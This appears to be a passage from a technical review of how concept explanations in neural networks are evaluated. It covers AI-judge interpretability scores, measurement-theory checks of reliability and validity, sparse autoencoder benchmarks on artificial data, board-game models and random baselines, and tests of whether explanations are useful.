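where s is the average similarity between q and the images in a set. If q⁺ is the new image that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The parameter α sets how confident the choice is. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

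Suppose a unit detects stripes. A new zebra photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its Δ is 0.3. A brick wall has similarities of 0.3 and 0.5, so its Δ is −0.2. The two Δ values differ by 0.5, so with an α of 6, p is σ(3), or about 0.95. If the unit's strong examples had nothing in common, both Δ values would be close to zero and p would be close to 0.5.

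Earlier experiments had produced human scores for 767 units from nine networks. Zimmermann and colleagues used 5% of these units to set α, the method's only adjustable number. Machine and human scores correlated at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for network averages. Because each human score comes from only about 30 people, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of at most about 0.82 for single units.

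They also made predictions before collecting any human data. In each of two networks, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85, though picking units from the two extremes probably raised it.

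This is the best evidence so far that a machine can replace people in a specific test of coherence. Automating the test also made a much larger study possible. The human comparison of nine networks had cost at least $12,000. With the automated test, Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate classifiers tend to have less interpretable units.

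Like the human task, the machine score uses only images from the two ends of the unit's range, so it doesn't test the activations in between.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also computes its scores from example images, but it scores four qualities separately. These are how clear the examples' common theme is, whether the examples contain several distinct meanings, how similar two concepts are, and how much a set of concepts repeats itself. Its user studies compare human perception with the scores for clarity, multiple meanings and similarity.

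### Testing the measures themselves

An automatic measure of explanation quality needs to be compared with the results of experiments on people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) made this comparison and found that the automatic scores it tested did not represent what makes an explanation interpretable to people.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) made such checks more systematic with measurement theory. Psychologists use this theory to assess whether a test or questionnaire is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to.

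Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of readability that needs no judge. They collect the words on which a concept is most active, along with the surrounding words whose removal changes the activation most. An embedding model turns each word into a vector, and the concept scores high if the vectors have high cosine similarity. One SAE latent in their study yielded words such as "north", "west", "east" and "southern", while another yielded "task", "carbohydrates", "radiation" and "musician". They score the words the model is most likely to produce when the concept is strongly active in the same way.

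They tested reliability in two main ways. For test-retest reliability, they scored the same concepts twice and correlated the results. For subset consistency, they scored each concept on J separate batches of text and computed Cronbach's alpha:

α = J/(J − 1) × (σ²_all − Σⱼσ²ⱼ) / σ²_all

Here σ²ⱼ is the variance of the concepts' scores on batch j, and σ²_all is the variance of their totals over all batches. If two batches each have a variance of 1 and agree perfectly, the totals have a variance of 4, so α is 2 × (4 − 2)/4 = 1. If the batches are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 2 and α is 0. Li and colleagues required at least 0.9 on both tests.

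The simulation score of Bills and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge, failed the retest, so two runs on the same concepts could rank them differently. Three other measures failed on subset consistency, including two older readability measures based on how often words occur together.

As a test of validity, three people rated each concept from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it. The rank correlation between their ratings and the cosine measure was 0.70 for the input words and 0.80 for the output words. GPT-4's score had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings for the input words, so it was nearly as valid there despite its poor reliability. Averaging several runs would probably make it more reliable, but one run already cost about $1 per concept. Li and colleagues recommend the cosine measure as an inexpensive substitute for people in large studies, and human evaluation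 where more rigour is needed.

One of their measures shows why both checks matter. It uses the same word vectors but compares them by straight-line distance instead of angle. Its scores are very stable, with a subset consistency of 0.98, but their rank correlation with the human ratings of the input words is only 0.26, so they are a poor guide to what people find readable.

A latent for the second item in any list would be easy to describe, but it would probably score badly on the cosine measure because its words would have little in common. The main experiments used only one layer of a very small language model, Pythia 70M, though Li and colleagues report similar results for other layers and for GPT-2.

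### Asking judges for an opinion

When an AI judge predicts activations, researchers can check its predictions against the network's real activations. Some studies instead ask AI models directly how good an explanation is, and researchers can check those answers only against people's opinions.

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan et al., 2026) did this for concept bottleneck models. Participants saw an image, its correct class, and two models' predictions, each with up to five of the concepts that contributed most to it. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. The study covered 300 images of birds, everyday objects and scenes. Three models gave three pairs per image, and three people judged each pair, for 2,700 judgments in total.

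People often disagreed. All three gave the same answer for only 31% of the pairs, and for 12% there was no majority.

The AI council is five small open-weight models that can read images. Each model rates one explanation at a time from 1 to 9, and the council's score is the sum of the five ratings. When most people preferred one explanation in a pair, the council's ranking matched theirs 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images where people were unanimous, agreement rose to 83.3%, so the council still disagreed with them on about one pair in six.

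Much of the council's lead over single judges seems to come from its finer scale. Single judges matched between 45.5% and 63.3% of the human preferences, but they could give both explanations the same rating, which counted as a miss. The council adds up five ratings, so it rarely produces a tie. When Karadag and colleagues included the pairs that people had called equal, the council matched 56.9% of the human verdicts and the best single judge matched 57.5%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. They also chose this council as the best of 21 combinations of judges and scales on the same human data, so its 70.7% match with human preferences is probably a little too high.

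Karadag and colleagues also tried showing the judges both explanations at once, as they had done with people. Swapping the order changed the preferred model in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the judge, so they decided against this format. Anyone who uses AI judges to compare two grids of images, as Bağcı and colleagues did, should check whether the order affects the result.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether two AI judges agree. The explanations in this study are texts that multimodal models wrote about their own image classifications, not descriptions of units inside a network. A GPT-5 model rated each text from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. A Qwen model rated the same texts, and 3,504 had usable ratings from both. Three researchers also rated a sample of 192 texts, with two people rating each text. The table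 gives the rank correlations.

| Quality | GPT judge and Qwen judge | GPT judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible to non-experts | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Specific to this image | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Names what sets the class apart | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Covers the important concepts in the image | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Concise | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Logically coherent | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Free of claims the image doesn't support | 0.34 | 0.38 |
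| Follows the required format | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Counts concepts correctly | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The judges agreed most on whether an explanation is easy to understand and least on whether it counts concepts correctly. A judge must decide what to count before it can score counting, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the two models interpret this differently. When the Qwen judge rated the texts again with more images, it agreed much better with its own earlier counting scores, at 0.52. The researchers also found counting hard to apply consistently.

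Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low correlation for unsupported claims to a ceiling effect, since most explanations scored close to 5 and the scores therefore varied little. They argue that the low correlation isn't evidence of an unreliable judge. That may be true, but a score that is near the maximum for almost every explanation can't help anyone choose between them.

In the row on format, the GPT judge agreed well with people but hardly agreed with the other judge. The samples differ somewhat, which may explain part of the gap. Still, agreement with people clearly supports only the judge that was tested, so a researcher who switches to another model has to repeat the comparison.

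### What a high score leaves open

All these scores automate judgments about coherence, how easy a concept is to name, or how good an explanation sounds. They do not show that the network uses the concept. In the gull example, an AI judge would easily recognise the direction for yellow beaks, even though it hardly affects the gull predictions. Li and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0 to 0.3 between their measures of readability and measures of faithfulness.

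The scores don't test recovery either, because a missing concept cannot lower them, and even latents from partly randomised autoencoders can score well.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers a partial remedy called intervention scoring. The researchers strengthen a latent while the model writes, and a judge reads the result. The score measures how much more probable the latent's description becomes for the judge:

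S = average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

If the judge gives the description "reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 50 after the altered text, the score for that pair is ln 20, or about 3. The study found a latent that makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, barely better than guessing. Across latents, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so a researcher who kept only the latents with high fuzzing scores would discard some that clearly affect the output. But a strong intervention on a latent can change what a model writes even if the model makes little use of that latent in ordinary text.

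Judges that give opinions may also share people's bias toward plausible explanations. The instructions in *CBX-Bench* reserve the top rating for explanations that an expert would find convincing, and they define faithfulness as whether the concepts' weights look plausible. The judge can't check more than that, because it has no data on what happens when a concept is removed from the model. An explanation that lists beaks, wings and feathers for a gull would probably get a high rating, while a faithful one that lists water might look like a mistake. Karadag and colleagues accept that a high rank doesn't prove an explanation faithful.

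If people share this bias, comparing the judge with them can't reveal it. The shared bias would count as agreement and make the judge look more valid. A larger council or a stronger model would not necessarily help, because a judge that imitates people better also imitates their mistakes. Tests that use real activations are less vulnerable to this bias, because a plausible description still loses points if it predicts the wrong texts.

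The problem matters because AI judges are now routine. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said that automated judges are almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text, since human annotation usually takes too long. Several found the scores hard to interpret or verify. One said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it". Under that rule, a judge that shares the user's bias would pass every check. An academic has people annotate a small part of the data and compares their answers with the automated scores. As with human raters, this works better if the sample includes some labels taken from other latents.

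## Do the metrics give the right verdict when the true concepts are known?

A label taken from another latent is a good test of a judge because researchers know it is wrong. They can run the same kind of check on a whole set of concepts by building artificial data, where they choose which concepts exist. If a metric gives a high score to an autoencoder that missed most of those concepts, its scores aren't reliable evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the true concepts.

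### Making activations to order

The experimenter chooses one direction in activation space for each feature. For each sample, a random process switches on a few features and gives each a strength. The sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, stands in for a layer's activations. The experimenter trains an SAE on many such samples without giving it the true directions, then compares the directions it learned with the true ones. No network produces or uses these activations, so the test covers recovery but not faithfulness.

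Suppose there are three features: stripes (1, 0, 0), redness (0, 1, 0) and roundness (0, 0, 1). Every image has exactly two of them, each with strength 1. An SAE could learn these three latents:

| Image | Activations | Direction of the only active latent |
|---|---|---|
| Red and striped | (1, 1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| Red and round | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.71, 0.71) |
| Striped and round | (1, 0, 1) | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |

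Each image lies along one latent's direction, so a reading of 1.41 reconstructs it perfectly. But no latent stands for stripes, redness or roundness alone. Training would favour this wrong solution because it uses fewer active latents than the correct one.

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

Explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and x̄ is the average of all the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. The SAE in the table scores 1. If all its readings were 20% too low, the squared error would be 0.08 per image. The images' average squared distance from their mean is 0.67, so the explained variance would still be 1 − 0.08/0.67 = 0.88.

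A matching score compares directions instead. It pairs each learned direction with a different true one to maximize the total cosine similarity, then averages the similarities of the pairs. In the example, every pair has a similarity of 0.71, so the score is 0.71. Some studies count the features whose closest latent has a cosine similarity above a cutoff. The SAE recovers all three features at a cutoff of 0.7 but none at 0.8, so a recovery percentage means little unless the cutoff is reported with it.

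### Good reconstruction, few true features

Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on a larger scale, with 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and an average of 20 active per sample. Most earlier tests had only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes recovery easier. They also favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

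The comparison covers four designs that differ in how they keep activations sparse. TopK keeps the 20 most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch, so one input can have 25 active latents and another 15. JumpReLU learns a cutoff for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested sets of latents, and the smallest set must reconstruct the activations on its own.

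In the simplest version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's better recovery to its stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

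Real features differ enormously in how often they occur, so in the other version some features were active in about 6% of samples and others in about 3 in a million. In this version, three designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK explained as much of the variance and recovered 43%. Almost all the features that the four designs recovered were among the most common.

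Explained variance barely reflects the loss because the features' frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, while the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss that rarer half and still reconstruct the activations almost as well. Someone looking for a rare but important concept, such as a particular kind of deception, could not tell from the score that the SAE had missed it.

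Real features also occur together, which this experiment left out. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of artificial data that includes it. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active at a time on average. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Siblings exclude each other, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Some features are also correlated across trees.

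The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Such an SAE can't represent every feature, and training encourages it to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem that SAEs should solve, but users can change the number of latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, uses the benchmark with one latent for each feature.

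The clearest mismatch between reconstruction and recovery comes from an SAE design called Matching Pursuit. It picks the latent that best fits the activations, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, it had the highest explained variance but one of the worst matching scores. When they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its matching score fell, because it used the accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

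Besides having the right direction, a latent must also be active on the right inputs. *SynthSAEBench* measures this with the F1-score, which is high only if a latent is active on most inputs that contain its feature and on few others. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

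Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark too. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 had almost the same explained variance, 0.897 and 0.891, but their average similarities to the true features were 0.64 and 0.49. Matryoshka did worst in these runs, although it did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different matching scores, so it is hard to say which design is best even when the true features are known.

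### Networks that play board games

Artificial activations don't come from a network that learned anything. As a compromise, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses small language models trained on records of chess or Othello games. These models receive only lists of moves, such as "e4 e5 Nf3", not the board. But the chess model produces a legal move 99.8% of the time, and simple classifiers can read the position of the pieces from its activations. The network must therefore keep track of the board, and anyone can work out the true position from the moves.

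Karvonen and colleagues defined a yes/no property for each kind of piece on each square, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, counting colours, which makes 768 properties. They then measured SAEs in two ways:

- Coverage finds the latent that best predicts each property, takes its F1-score, and averages these scores over all properties.
- Board reconstruction uses only latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property. It predicts that a piece is on a square if any such latent is active, and compares the resulting board with the real one.

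The two metrics can differ a lot. Suppose four latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different quarter of the positions where it occurs, with no false positives. Each has an F1-score of 0.4, so coverage for this property is 0.4, even though together they identify the knight every time. The table gives the best scores for each approach.

| | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
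|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained on the true board | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recovered most of the board, though usually not with one latent per property, and the classifiers show that some information was lost.

The usual metrics were more reliable here than on artificial data. SAEs that combined good reconstruction with few active latents also had the best coverage and board reconstruction, and they looked most coherent to the researchers who inspected them. But the usual metrics did not capture finer differences. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents performed equally well on reconstruction and sparsity, but the larger ones had better coverage and board reconstruction.

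The researchers still chose the list of properties themselves. They added strategic properties such as pins, based on their knowledge of chess, but a network might rely on patterns that no player has named. A low coverage score is therefore as ambiguous as a low score on Broden.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In the board-game table, SAEs on a random network score close to zero on board reconstruction. A metric for language models should also give low scores to SAEs on a random network, since a network with random weights has learned no concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

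They trained SAEs on each normal model and on several random versions of it. One version had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals, and another was the model before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers for every word, even when a word repeated. They then had an AI judge score the descriptions of 100 latents per SAE with the fuzzing test.

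For the largest model, the trained and random networks' scores overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the trained network scored higher than the random one, which agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. Reconstruction scores were also similar for trained and random networks in many settings.

A random network can produce describable latents because the text it reads already has a sparse structure. Most words are rare, and each has its own direction at the input. If an activation vector is 2f₁ + 3f₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives 2Wf₁ + 3Wf₂, which is still a sum of two directions with the same strengths. Random layers therefore preserve much of the sparse structure, and Heap and colleagues found signs in small experiments that the layers may even strengthen it. They leave open whether preserving or strengthening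 the structure matters more.

The latents in random networks are less impressive than their scores, because they tend to respond to only one word or a handful of words. A latent for the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity perfectly, but it reveals nothing that the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, and found a difference between trained and random models that the interpretability score had missed. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but not in random models.

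Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also suggest why chess gave a different result. Rare words often correspond to concepts, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or stand out in the list of moves, so a random network doesn't capture it automatically.

### Six scores for real language models

For ordinary language models nobody has a list of true features or a board to compare with. Researchers rely instead on *SAEBench* (2025), a suite that has become the standard way to compare SAEs. Six of its metrics are meant to measure overall quality:

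- Sparse probing picks the few latents that best separate, for example, French texts from others, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can do the job with those latents alone.
- Sae-probes is a later version of sparse probing with 113 tasks instead of five datasets and a more careful way of training the classifier.
- Automated interpretability is the accuracy of an AI judge that predicts a latent's activity from its description.
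- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as texts in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when one removes the latents most associated with gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.
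- The RAVEL score measures whether changing some latents can edit one fact about a thing without disturbing other facts about it.

The last metric comes from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for many kinds of interpretability method. In a typical test, researchers take the latents' values for "Tokyo" and copy some of them into the place where the model reads "Paris". A good edit makes the model answer that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for keeping the facts that should stay the same.

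### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network. Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps the random direction it started with, but the encoder can still learn when the latent should be active.
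- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent stay random. Training can change only the latent's direction and cutoff.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

The study's main result is that such baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing (the RAVEL score). But these numbers don't all come from the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK show.

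| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly on editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, the only baseline whose directions can move within a limit during training. It also comes within 0.02 or 0.03 of the trained SAE on interpretability, whereas only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder score above 0.7.

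"Match" also overstates how close some of these results are. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training three times and tested 30 comparisons across two language models. The trained SAE did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its latents have practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given true feature. But a latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. That is high in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. The encoder also learns without this constraint.

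A further experiment suggests that this freedom matters. The editing score was 0.73 with a limit of 0.8, 0.71 with a limit of 0.9 and 0.68 with a limit of 0.95, compared with 0.56 for directions that had the same kind of random start but couldn't move at all. So the small movements seem to improve the score, although a striking amount of it remains when they are so restricted.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) includes a check that helps explain the frozen decoder's result. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent was active at the right times but had another latent's direction. Another version had random weights throughout and the same number of active latents.

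| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Sae-probes, five latents | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP, ten latents removed | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the directions doesn't change the top three metrics, because they use only the latents' activity. We therefore can't tell from a good score on them whether a latent's direction is right, and we should expect an SAE with random directions and a trained encoder to do well. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these metrics. Its probing score is 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so its advantage over guessing is more than a third smaller than the trained SAE's.

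All six metrics can distinguish the original SAE from a completely random one. However, the random SAE still scores about 0.75 on the two probing metrics, which could look like a good result without this baseline. With thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the classifier selects those.

The same problem affects visual inspection. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, a model that processes images, by looking at photographs that activate each latent at different strengths. Some trained latents showed clearer themes, but many were ambiguous and weren't always easy to tell from random ones.

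### Noise, training and the truth

Chanin's main experiments examine the six metrics more systematically. Chanin co-wrote both *SAEBench* and *SynthSAEBench*, so this is partly a review of Chanin's own work. To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores comes from the metric.

Some metrics are much noisier than others. If a researcher scores two SAEs once each, a gap of 0.008 on sae-probes with five latents is enough to conclude that one is better. On sparse probing with one latent, the gap must be 0.035, which is larger than the headline difference of 0.03 between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. TPP is the worst case, because with the usual ten latents removed, the gap must be about 0.039, which is larger than its average score of 0.025.

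Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. SCR and TPP can remove from two to 500 latents, and with 500 both scores fell as training went on. With the usual ten, SCR still fell for two of four SAEs. Chanin treats this as an obvious sign of a bad metric, since it implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the falling scores don't prove that the metric is bad, because training optimises reconstruction and sparsity and could in principle make the latents worse as concepts.

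Another test compared four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, and trained each variant three times. Researchers often have to choose between designs that differ this little. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those measure reconstruction. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the RAVEL score. On several popular scores, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant won in each training run, so a study that trained each variant once would have picked the best design mostly by luck.

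None of this shows whether a metric measures the right thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built versions of three metrics for that data. One probing task, for instance, was to tell whether feature 1,347 is active. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and the matching score across the SAEs. The SAEs had room for only about a quarter of the features, so Chanin used the rest as a control, since a metric shouldn't reward an SAE for features it has no latents for.

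| Metric | Features the SAE should cover | Control features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing agrees fairly well with the ground truth, including for more complicated concepts that combine two or three features, where correlations were up to 0.87. Its main weakness is that decent SAEs score too similarly for a researcher to choose among them, although it can still be used to reject poor ones. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features, even though their matching scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

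TPP in its usual form is unrelated to the ground truth, and it correlates better with the control features than with the features that should matter. SCR looks acceptable with ten latents removed, but with 500 removed it ranks better SAEs lower.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, with the true feature directions and exactly the right activations. On SCR, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even with the usual ten latents. This is possibly because the perfect SAE needs only one latent for a simple attribute, so the test also removes nine latents unrelated to the bias. A researcher who used SCR to guide improvements could move further from the perfect SAE.

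Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Automated interpretability and RAVEL have not been tested against known concepts, because artificial features have no names for a judge to read and no language model whose answers researchers could edit. These are the scores researchers most often use to argue that latents are meaningful and that the model depends on them, so the lack of a test is a serious gap.

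### What if real concepts are different?

Anyone who tests on artificial data must first decide what a concept is. In *SynthSAEBench*, a concept is a single straight direction, and activations are sums of a few such directions. Whether real networks work this way is a main point of dispute. For example, a network may represent the days of the week as a circle, in which case there is no list of directions to recover. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

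They reply that the benchmark is a minimum requirement. SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few directions, which holds in the benchmark, so they ought to succeed there. If a design fails on the benchmark, concepts that aren't straight directions can't be the only reason it fails on real models. The benchmark also reproduces some patterns from real language models. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs do well on *SAEBench* despite mediocre reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on *SAEBench*.

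This argument has a gap for designs. Artificial data are simpler than real activations in the ways their makers know about, but could be harder in others. Random directions, for example, have none of the structure that training might give to real ones. Success on artificial data doesn't necessarily carry over to real activations either. TopK was far ahead on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, but on real activations its restricted versions were about as close to the trained SAE as those of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues suspect its lead was an artefact of the simple setup.

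The reply is stronger for metrics. A metric is supposed to rank SAEs by quality whatever the details of the data, so one clear case where it ranks a worse SAE above a better one shows that it doesn't. Explained variance fails this way with Matching Pursuit, and SCR fails with the perfect SAE. These counterexamples hold even if real concepts are not straight directions.

Researchers who doubt the assumption can also build data that don't depend on it. Bhalla and colleagues created artificial activations from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, and trained TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs captured the shapes best at an intermediate level of sparsity. At other levels the shapes were still recoverable, but only with further analysis of the latents. A score that matches each concept to a single latent would miss them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider evaluating SAEs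 on such data an open challenge.

Small changes to the data can reverse the verdict on a metric. Chanin repeated the tests on several variants of the artificial data, which differed in properties such as how often features are active. Across these variants, SCR's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tested SCR on only one variant might have called it excellent or useless, depending on the variant. Nobody knows which variant most closely matches a real language model, so we can't tell whether a high SCR score there indicates good concept explanations.

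## Can usefulness be measured instead?

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers could do without a model's true concepts. They consider it unclear whether a language model has true concepts, and an imperfect account might still help someone debug a strange failure or detect deception. They therefore ask whether an explanation improves results on a task that anyone can describe without mentioning interpretability, and whether it does so about as well as existing tools.

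### Watermarks on cartons

Chormai and colleagues report that VGG16, an image classifier, recognises cartons partly by the Chinese-character watermarks on some photographs of that class. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't expose this kind of shortcut if the same feature appears in the test photographs.

They applied DRSA, their method for splitting one heatmap into several, to the class "carton" with four subspaces. In heatmaps for a few training photographs, only the fourth subspace clearly highlighted the watermark. They then used AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) to measure how well this subspace's relevance separates photographs with the watermark from the rest.

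Suppose three watermarked photographs have readings of 9, 6 and 3, and two clean ones have readings of 4 and 1. The watermarked photograph has the higher reading in five of the six possible pairs of one watermarked and one clean photograph, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a cutoff.

The fourth subspace reached 0.909. SpRAy, an earlier method that clusters whole heatmaps, reached 0.842 with the best of its four clusters. Chormai and colleagues expect a larger gap when the position of the misleading feature varies between images.

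Next they removed the subspace's contribution from the carton score f:

f_refined = f − max(0, R₄ − average R₄)

R₄ is the relevance of the fourth subspace, and its average is taken over the carton photographs in the training data. The subspace also carries some legitimate evidence, so the correction subtracts only the excess over that average. If the average is 2, a watermarked crate photograph with a relevance of 5 loses 3 points, while a photograph with a relevance of 1.5 loses nothing.

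For the test, they used photographs of cartons and of four classes that VGG16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton photographs lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, more than half of the loss, while retraining the network's last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points.

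Retraining, the more conventional repair, worked better, but it requires knowing about the watermark beforehand, making images that contain it, and deciding how many to include. DRSA needs none of this, although a person still has to recognise the watermark in the heatmaps. Chormai and colleagues already knew about this watermark from earlier work, so the experiment is a better measure of the repair than of the chance of discovering an unknown shortcut.

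In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), study participants carry out the discovery step by looking through the concepts of two image classifiers and marking those that seem irrelevant to the class. For one classifier, the researchers had added some potentially misleading concepts to the list, and they can check the participants' answers against these additions.

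### Can people predict what the model will do?

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its decisions, including its mistakes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used this test with 1,150 people. The explanations were heatmaps, but the same design works for concept explanations.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new images without any explanation. An explanation shown during the test could give away the answer. For example, a heatmap that was entirely red for "wolf" and entirely blue for "husky" would allow perfect predictions without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

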